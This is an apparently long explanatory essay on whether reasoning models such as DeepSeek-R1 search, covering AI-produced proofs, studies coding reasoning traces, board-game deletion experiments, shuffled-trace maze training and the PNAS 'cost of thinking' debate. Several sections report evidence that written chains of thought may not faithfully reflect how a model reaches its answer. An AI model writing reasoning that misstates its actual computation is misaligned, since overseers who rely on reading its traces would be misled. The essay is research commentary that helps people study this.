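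DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 79.8% on an average single attempt. It also reports that GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when researchers took the most common of 64 answers. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent attempts can't build on each other, whereas a reasoning model can go back and correct itself within one attempt. That may be so, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because GPT-4o is not the model R1 was made from, and taking the most common answer can miss a right answer that appears in, say, 5 of the 64 attempts.

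DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, gave no meaningful gains on the AIME, but the method worked once the team moved to larger models. This would be expected if training needs existing ability to amplify. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained conventionally. That model dates from August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned its habits from the output of reasoning models.

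The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that would find a proof once in ten million attempts can in one sense already produce it, but the wait would be too long to be useful. For practical purposes, a model that starts finding the proof much more often has gained a new ability. The higher success rate doesn't show whether the model finds the proof by comparing alternatives or in some other way.

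### Search in the software around the model

A good deal of visible search takes place after training, in the software around the model. The simplest kind is repeated sampling. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. Greenblatt's method is a clearer case of search, because his software tested each of 2,048 candidate programs and rejected those that failed.

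In a more elaborate arrangement, which Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, the software repeatedly gets feedback on a candidate solution and produces a slightly better version. In one kind, a language model writes many candidate rules for an ARC puzzle, in English or Python, and the software checks which ones reproduce the examples. The best candidates become the starting point for the next round. In another kind, one model writes a chain of thought, a second comments on it, and the first revises it.

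Such loops can raise scores a lot. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition of the test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Inside a refinement loop built by the company Poetiq, the same model scored 54% at $31 per puzzle, so the 23 extra points came from the loop.

A system can also run a model in a loop with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the system returns any error messages to the model so it can try again. The evaluation is as clear-cut as in chess, because a formal proof either passes or fails. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, and Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati and Mitchell both see such software around the model as one reason the best systems work so well.

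Users can usually see these loops now because they build them or pay for them separately. Chollet and colleagues expect AI companies to move general-purpose versions behind their own interfaces. Customers would then have no way of knowing whether one chain or a thousand had produced an answer, just as outsiders couldn't tell with o1.

### How AI produced the proofs of 2026

Mathematical results are the most impressive evidence of what reasoning models can do, so it matters how much search went into them. In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. He had a construction based on a square grid, in which the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by describing,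 for infinitely many values of n, a set of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI (2026) states that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, not one "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, who checked and simplified the result, add in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, another OpenAI system, to improve the presentation. By these accounts, no tree search or proof checker guided the model while it worked.

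When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether a tool such as Lean had helped, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". This is a fair description of the setup, but it is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is human-like, because a pocket calculator doesn't use Lean either. The lack of an external checker rules out only one way in which the process could have differed from a mathematician's.

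Bubeck also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought publicly, but the company released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had prepared using Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI did not release the original output. The company has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. A summary can show which ideas came up, but it is a poor guide to how many others the model tried, how often it repeated itself, or how it decided to move on, which are details that would help to identify a search.

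The mathematicians' comments show how hard it is to judge the process from the result. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. He describes a chain of thought that moved quickly through a vast range of ideas from different fields and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof of the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not say that this happened.

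Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hint an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the expert could do this in time t after a hint that takes k bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hint the expert could try every possible one. A 10-bit hint means 1,024 possibilities, and a 40-bit hint means about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints such as "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". These are standard advice, and he suspects that the full list would be short. If so, a solver could find the proof either by trying one generic idea after another or by guessing well, and the proof would look the same in both cases.

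The solved problems were also a selection from those attempted. Daniel Litt observes that AI systems have done their best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that one can't tell from a published success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried others without success (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Attempting many problems, checking the results and keeping the good ones is a search over problems, even if the model tackles each one in a single run.

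OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in October. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, one model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The release contained 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently even approximately. The conjecture is that, given a system of simple equations of which 99% can hold at once, it is computationally hard to satisfy even 1% of them.

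If models only retrieved and recombined familiar arguments, their proofs should look familiar to experts. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof for weeks and found that its main innovation is a new code, meaning a redundant way of writing down information. Earlier attempts had been blocked by the limitations of two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), written by Moshkovitz's husband, reports that the new code gets around those limitations. Moshkovitz describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test", so the construction is original but recognizably based on a known code. She also says that OpenAI's write-up isn't especially readable for human mathematicians.

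This counts against the crudest version of the retrieval view, in which a model can only find a solution that closely resembles a stored one. We can't tell from it whether the model found the new code by trying and rejecting hundreds of others or by reasoning directly to it. An unreadable write-up also doesn't show that the thinking behind it was alien, since people who find a proof after a long struggle often write it up badly too.

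For some results, the public doesn't know which loops ran outside the model. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up a certain class of problems. The company used its own research harness with an internal Claude model, and Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much the harness contributed. The harness may have carried out the search itself by proposing approaches and discarding the ones that failed, or it may only have passed the question to the model, in which case any search happened inside the model.

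Formal checking can also come after the discovery. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's account of its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. The models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on September 9, 2026, and finished the Lean version on October 16. Lean therefore confirmed the full argument more than a month after the models wrote it, although Lean could have been used on parts of it earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November, made with Claude, also came with a lot of Lean code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon compressed the code to 300,000 lines, and then to as few as 76,000. The extra code could be left over from a search, or it could just be untidy writing. A Lean file contains a valid proof of the theorem but not the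 approaches that the model abandoned.

More openness from the companies would settle many of these questions, but not all of them. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, its training procedure and the code to run it, so anyone can confirm that the software extends a single text one token at a time and builds no tree. But the code and training procedure don't show how the network chooses each token. It might compare several continuations in its activations before writing one, or it might reproduce whatever tended to come next in successful attempts. Training would have rewarded both equally, because it rewarded right answers however the network arrived at them.

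## What the written reasoning shows, and whether it drives the answer

The code and training procedure don't show how a model gets from a question to an answer, so many researchers study the chain of thought instead. R1's traces are full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and parts of them read like a person working on paper. Before treating this resemblance as evidence about the model's procedure, researchers need to check whether it holds up in a systematic count, since it's easy to pick out the passages that sound human. They also need to check whether the text affects the answer, because a model could write a careful comparison of two options and then choose on some other basis.

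Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Text can affect an answer without being faithful. For example, a small model's scores rose when Zhang and colleagues forced it to begin with "Alright", a word that doesn't describe any computation.

### Coding traces like think-aloud records

The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld based a theory of mathematical problem-solving on hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud. He divided their work into "episodes", such as reading the problem, planning and verifying. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used his categories to label by hand all 3,087 sentences in 38 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. For example, they labeled "Maybe we can try substituting different values" as exploring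 and "But wait, hold on" as monitoring. When the category changed, the most likely changes were from reading to analysis, from planning to carrying out the plan, and from exploring to analysis.

The researchers think this pattern aligns strongly with human behavior, but they coded no human solutions for comparison. Almost any competent solver would read the problem before analyzing it and plan a step before carrying it out.

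In a later, larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave 100 olympiad-level problems to 15 models and used GPT-5 to label the resulting 410,991 sentences. GPT-5 agreed with human labels 86% of the time on a test set of 7,067 sentences. The table gives the share of text in four of the eight categories for two reasoning models and two ordinary ones.

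| Model | Analyzing | Carrying out | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 16% | 64% | 0.2% | 4% |

Reasoning models also often moved from exploring to monitoring and back, or from verifying to more exploring, while ordinary models mostly proceeded without returning to earlier steps. These loops look like a search, which generates options, evaluates them and backtracks.

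But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in the second row, divides its text much as R1 does, although it is a far weaker model. It is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. The proportions therefore reflect the kind of text a model has learned to write much more than how well it reasons.

Li, Fan and colleagues also tried to predict from the labels which of 500 traces ended in a correct answer. Traces were more often correct when exploring led to monitoring or fresh analysis, and less often correct when they contained a lot of exploring or when exploring led directly to an answer. Hard problems probably cause both more exploring and more errors, and the statistical model had no measure of difficulty, so these results don't show that exploring does harm.

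### A comparison with people on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected records of people thinking aloud as well as model traces. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backward from the goal and assessing one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 then scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The full collection has 192,212 traces from 18 models. The direct comparison with people uses 1,346 think-aloud records on 30 problems and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems.

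Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there, even after adjusting for length. The two clearest exceptions were awareness of one's circumstances and awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities. For example, one problem asked participants to imagine a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant reflected that it hurt because "timely texting is important to me". The model Olmo-3-7B wrote more than twice as much and set about breaking down "the situation the user described". Part of the difference in counts may arise because people who think aloud tend to leave well-practiced steps unsaid.

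People and models differed most when they failed. On the scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's records averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the gap was 0.18. A model's trace is therefore almost as coherent when the answer is wrong, which makes failures harder to spot by reading the trace.

The size of this contrast is uncertain, however, because GPT-4.1 both coded the traces and graded the answers. For problems with no single right answer, it graded against a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rambling spoken answer might therefore have counted against a person twice, as incoherent and as wrong.

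On problems with no clear goal or fixed method, people talked slightly more about their goals and their own limits than they did on well-defined problems, while models wrote less about both and checked their work less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check themselves from training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, models write "let me check" partly out of habit from training, and not always in response to doubt.

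The researchers then turned the typical order of steps in successful traces into written instructions and put these before the problem. The five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on the loosely defined problems, while the five least accurate lost 3.6 points on average across all types. Capable models can therefore do better when told how to organize their work. But the instructions also explained how to carry out each step on that type of problem, so the gain may not come from the order alone.

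### Traces as conversations

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that reasoning models succeed because their traces imitate a debate between different points of view rather than one person thinking. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each trace contained questions and answers, shifts in perspective, conflicts between views or attempts to reconcile them. On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

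The judge also divided traces into voices. It found seven in the trace R1 produced when rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One proposed stylistic alternatives, and another objected that a draft had added "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that the judge can count speakers where there are several, but not that a single model's trace contains anything like separate speakers. The judge might well also find several voices in the writing of one person arguing both sides of a question.

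Kim and colleagues also experimented on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into thousands of separate features, and chose a feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened this feature while the model worked on the puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the traces contained more questions, changes of perspective and checks. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

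This effect is large, but it doesn't establish that debate caused it. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the gain was specific to the "Oh!" feature. The intervention also changed the activations directly, so the better answers could have come from the extra checking in the text or from effects of the changed activations that never appeared in the text. In the researchers' statistical breakdown, the checking, planning and similar behavior they had coded accounted for less than a quarter of the effect.

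Their training experiments also give the idea some support. Two small models that first learned to write their reasoning as a conversation then improved faster under reinforcement learning than versions that first learned to write it as a monologue.

### Search trees in a board game

A board game makes it easier to measure which options a model compared and how it chose between them, which labels like "exploring" don't show. Chen and colleagues had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only a summary of their reasoning, so the researchers analyzed 9,696 complete traces from the other 14.

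GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, using only moves explicitly considered in the trace. A sentence like "White has a piece at (1,3)" only describes the board, so it adds nothing to the tree. A person also drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. These trees had the same depth as GPT-5's in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single position.

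Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more at the higher of two effort settings, although its weights were the same. Trees averaged 1.78 plies deep, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. When the researchers used breadth and depth together to predict win rates, only breadth improved the prediction. Depth and breadth rose together in this small group of models, so the study can't rule out that depth makes some difference.

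Chen and colleagues next tested which choice rule best predicted the moves. They compared minimax backup, the myopic rule, the blend of the two, and a baseline that ignored the tree and scored every legal move. All four scored positions by counting features, as van Opheusden and colleagues' model does. Under all four, the probability of a move with value V_i is e^(V_i) divided by the sum of e^V over all the moves considered.

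The earlier example with moves A and B shows how this can tell the rules apart. A scored 5 immediately and 1 after the opponent's best reply, while B scored 3 either way. The myopic rule gives A a probability of e^5/(e^5 + e^3), or about 0.88. Minimax gives it e^1/(e^1 + e^3), or about 0.12. If a model keeps playing moves like A, the myopic rule predicts its choices much better than minimax does.

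The myopic rule fitted better than minimax for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the model's actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. In the blend, the weight on deeper positions was close to zero. When tested on artificial moves generated from each rule, the method identified the correct rule in both directions for 12 of the 13 models. The myopic rule still fitted best when the analysis was repeated with a more general set of features, but for three models the weight on deeper positions was between 0.21 and 0.44, so look-ahead may have had some influence on those.

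A myopic player can still respond to threats. If the opponent has three pieces in a row with an open square beside them, the position already scores badly, so the player can block without imagining the opponent's winning move. Models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

### Deleting parts of the working

The fitted rules show which description matches the moves, but not whether the written reasoning caused them. To test that, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph by the move it covered and how far ahead the analysis went. The researchers deleted selected paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace as its own reasoning, and had it name a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision, since the model could otherwise copy it. Deleting only those paragraphs changed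 the move on at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they deleted more.

| What else the researchers deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping text about the first step only | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping text about the opponent's replies only | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
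| All analysis of the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the decision, while deleting the analysis of a rejected move almost never did. Once the text about the first step was restored, the look-ahead text made little further difference.

The contribution of the first-step text is less clear, because deleting all analysis of a move also deletes the proposal to play it. The model's answer may have depended more on the proposal than on the evaluation.

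The experiment also does not show that the look-ahead had no influence while the model was writing. Suppose a model considers (2,4), works out that it can answer the reply at (1,3), and then writes in a new paragraph that (2,4) is strong. The researchers would keep that paragraph because it mentions only the first step, even though it contains the result of the look-ahead. The deletion shows that the model does not need the look-ahead once it has written a verdict. The fitted rules are better evidence that look-ahead seldom shaped the verdict, because if it often had, minimax should have predicted the moves better.

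On the remaining 40% to 68% of turns, the models chose the same move even without any of their analysis of it. They must have based that choice on the rest of the trace, such as the description of the board, or on computation in the activations. The trace therefore influences the choice but is an incomplete record of how the models made it.

The study covers one game and open models released in 2025 or earlier. Its comparison of depth is also uneven, because counting the moves in a trace leaves out anything the network computed without writing it down, while human depth is estimated from people's play.

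Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out look-ahead but not use it. The network may be bad at passing values back up a tree that is spread over a long text, or it may have learned simpler rules, such as responding to obvious threats. Its representation of the board may also become unreliable a few moves ahead, so ignoring the deeper moves would be sensible. People new to a game also choose short-sightedly, but planning takes them effort, so they have a reason to stop when it no longer helps.

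### Training on the wrong working

Kambhampati's group altered the written reasoning that models learn from. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models learned no ordinary language. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the correct path.

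The search records came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of squares it could continue from and picks the one with the lowest score, which is the number of steps needed to reach the square plus an estimate of the steps left. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, so a square that takes 5 steps to reach and lies 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal scores 5 + 7 = 12. The record shows each square when A* adds it to the list or finishes with it, so another program can check every line, which isn't possible with R1's long, informal traces.

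A model trained on 500,000 such examples found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 10.0% for the same network trained on mazes and answers alone. When the first model's path was correct, its search record was also valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate test, with a model trained on fewer mazes, correct paths came with valid records less often as the mazes became harder. On the hardest group, only about half of the correct paths did.

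Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze kept its correct answer but came with the search record of a different maze. A model trained on this data solved 83.3% of new mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct records, though none of the search records it produced were valid. In another pair of models, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, the one trained on shuffled records solved 95.4% of unfamiliar, cave-like mazes, against 62.1% for the one trained on correct records.

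When the training text mixed correct and shuffled records, accuracy fell as the shuffled share rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. The researchers conclude that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

Reinforcement learning did not make the records more trustworthy overall. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding correct paths. The model that had learned from correct records of random-wall mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on such mazes, while the share of its correct answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding model for the first kind of maze, that share stayed at about 98%. A model trained on shuffled records reached 99.5% accuracy but wrote no valid records.

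In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues removed the meaning altogether by training small models to write rows of dots where the working would normally go. These models succeeded on two artificial problems where models that had to answer at once failed, though they needed specially designed training data. Dots can help because the network runs again for every token it writes, and each run can add to a calculation in the activations. Extra runs may also have helped the models trained on shuffled records, since those records give the network thousands of them before it has to answer.

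These experiments show that a model can benefit from training on written reasoning that is wrong, irrelevant or empty, but they don't show that R1 ignores its own reasoning. A model trained on shuffled records can be expected to disregard their content, because that content never helped it reach the right answer. A reasoning model trained on its own attempts can learn to rely on a subtotal or a correction whenever that leads to more right answers. The test of validity is also very strict, because one wrong line makes an entire A* record invalid, even though a mathematician's notes can contain a slip and still lead to the proof.

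### Whether to call the traces thoughts

Kambhampati attributes the text's benefit to approximate retrieval. Added text changes the probabilities of what comes next, so it can cue a solution similar to one in the training data. The text can do this even if it isn't an argument for the answer or doesn't make sense to a reader.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) develop a related idea in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the position paper from his group, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They call the extra text a "prompt augmentation". If T is the task and PA is the added text, the augmentation helps when

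P(the output for T + PA solves T) > P(the output for T alone solves T).

On this view, reinforcement learning teaches a model to write its own helpful additions. The paper presents this as a speculative direction for research. The view fits the shuffled mazes and the effect of "Alright", but the inequality also holds for a valid derivation, which makes the right answer more likely too. So we can't use the formula to tell whether a particular trace works as a cue or as an argument.

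The position paper's main claim is narrower than its title might suggest. It concerns whether the traces lead to the answer in a logical way that a user can rely on, and leaves aside whether they are "human-like", which the paper considers hard to define. Besides the maze experiments, it describes a study by the same group in which Llama and Qwen models trained to answer questions using examples with incorrect intermediate steps but correct final answers did better than models trained on correct steps. In another of the group's experiments, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept its answer even when it was wrong. The paper therefore recommends checking the solution itself rather than judging it by how convincing the trace looks.

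Kambhampati and colleagues also object to DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training. A person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind. They argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that after it writes "aha", its next calculation differs only because there is one more token in the text. But the lack of a lasting memory doesn't show that the model has nothing to report. The network has to calculate a high probability for "aha" before it writes the word, and the activations in that calculation could represent that an earlier step was wrong. The word alone doesn't show whether they do, so finding out requires examining the network.

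The paper also criticizes the society-of-thought study, arguing that such analyses don't connect the story a reader finds in a trace with the final answer. This is a fair objection to counting voices, but it applies less well to the experiment with the "Oh!" feature, which did change the answers. That experiment didn't establish how much of the change came through the text.

The four-in-a-row study provides the best reply to the broader position. In models that people use, deleting certain paragraphs of the written reasoning changed up to 60% of moves, so the reasoning can affect the answer. The study doesn't support the idea that a trace is a transparent record, though, because the look-ahead in those same traces had little effect on the moves.

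One can also object that people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable. The position paper cites a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on this point, but applies it to explanations people give afterward. People produce think-aloud records while they work, as models produce chains of thought, but these records are incomplete too. Psychologists still use them and compare them with other evidence, as van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model of human planning with thinking times and eye movements. A language model's unreliable trace can be useful in the same way if researchers test it against the model's choices.

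We don't know how far the results apply to the strongest models. The most striking ones come from small networks trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it is also small. Outsiders can't repeat the deletion experiment on the leading companies' best models because they don't have the raw traces.

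Kambhampati and colleagues think that further training on outcomes alone may make traces even less interpretable, because nothing in the reward keeps the text readable. On the other hand, a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a long proof requires intermediate results that don't fit into that computation, the model has to write them down in a form it can use later.

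## Comparing models' effort and errors with people's

If a hard problem forces a model to write down more intermediate results, the length of its trace may measure effort even where the text doesn't reliably describe the computation. Researchers can then compare trace lengths with people's response times to test whether the same problems are hard for both. They can also check whether models and people make the same mistakes.

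The best-known comparison of effort is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in PNAS. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to ARC's puzzles on colored grids. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both. Nobody had designed the models to match people in this way, and Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking".

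### Two correlations

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports two main correlations for DeepSeek-R1 between the time people took and the length of the model's traces, 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The within-task figure is the average of the correlations calculated separately for the problems in each task. The across-task figure is the correlation between the seven tasks' average times and their average trace lengths.

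Tasks can match when the problems within them do not. Here is an invented example with two tasks of three problems each:

| Task | People's times (seconds) | Trace lengths (tokens) | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2, 3, 4 | 90, 70, 80 | 3 seconds, 80 tokens |
| Grid puzzles | 60, 70, 80 | 9,000, 7,000, 8,000 | 70 seconds, 8,000 tokens |

Within each task, the model tends to write less on the problems that take people longer (a correlation of −0.5). But people take far longer on grid puzzles than on sums, and the model writes far more, so the averages for each task agree.

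The figure of 0.97 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Averaging removes disagreements about individual problems, and the tasks are so different that many crude measures, such as the amount of text in each problem, might rank them in much the same order. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since seven tasks in random order would match the human order only one time in 5,040.

Trace length matches people's response times less closely within tasks than across them. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variance in response time between problems of the same kind. The correlation also varies a lot by task. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the data on the ARC puzzles and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. These puzzles are the most demanding task and contribute a lot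 to the high across-task correlation.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply. In one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) point out that if longer traces reflect work the problem requires, changing their length should change how often the model is right. They tested this on six of the tasks by varying the effort setting of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and, in one condition, removing the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which takes people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions, so a model may have learned to write more when a problem looks hard, whether or not the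 extra text helps.

Part of their result may be a ceiling effect. If a model already gets nearly every sum right, more working can't improve its score, so Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found that, on a different task, more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems. But a ceiling doesn't explain why accuracy held up without a reasoning trace. On many of these problems, the model apparently didn't need the working whose length the original study had measured.

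Yueqing Hu, first author on *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, raised a different concern in another letter, that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without describing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can account for the effort of human thinking even if the trace doesn't describe the computation faithfully. This is a fair answer, since a stopwatch can also measure how long someone thinks without revealing their thoughts.

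Token counts are a good measure of effort only if most of the tokens contribute to the answer, though. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Such padding doesn't weaken the correlation if it grows in proportion to the useful text, but it could produce the correlation by itself if a model pads more when a problem looks hard. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a difference in the length of traces, like a difference in people's response times, need not reflect a difference in the mental process a researcher wants to study.

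Marin Dujmović's objection, which would hold even if every token were useful, is that two systems can have similar performance profiles but work in completely different ways. Dujmović compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang, they defended it at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, that is a claim about what the problems demand, and it leaves open how they are solved. This claim is more modest than MIT News' summary of the original study, which said reasoning models have a "human-like approach to thinking" in at least one important way. Even then, the researchers said they did not know whether models represent information as the brain does or how they turn it into solutions.

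The modest claim is plausible because the effort a problem takes depends partly on the problem itself. Adding three numbers takes two additions and adding two numbers takes one, so any solver that works step by step, whether a child or a computer program, will spend longer on three numbers. We would expect models' effort to match people's if they used the same procedure, and often even if they didn't.

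A match between a model's effort or errors and people's is weak evidence of a shared procedure if different procedures would often produce the same match. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a match is 0.9 if the procedures are the same and 0.6 if they differ. A match then multiplies the odds of a shared procedure by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 20% probability to about 27%. For stronger evidence, researchers need a match that different procedures would be unlikely to produce.

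### Varying the effort, the training and the task

Hu and Wang looked for such a match by running two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC. Within tasks, the correlations with people's times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only limits length.

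But the effort setting barely changed the traces. On arithmetic, they were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang write that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference to the match as if it did, and by convention moderate evidence requires a factor of at least three. The setting can matter on other tasks, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger search trees at higher effort in the four-in-a-row study.

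The arithmetic results are more informative. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, problems without a carry with problems that had one, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. They tested problems in digits and in words, with both models and at all three settings, for 48 comparisons in total. In 47 of them, the models used more tokens on the harder version.

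This count reflects only the direction of the difference, so a few extra tokens count as much as a few hundred. The three settings also produced very similar arithmetic traces, so there was less independent evidence than the number 48 suggests. And some of the extra tokens may come from copying, because a trace that repeats the problem gets longer when the problem contains more numbers.

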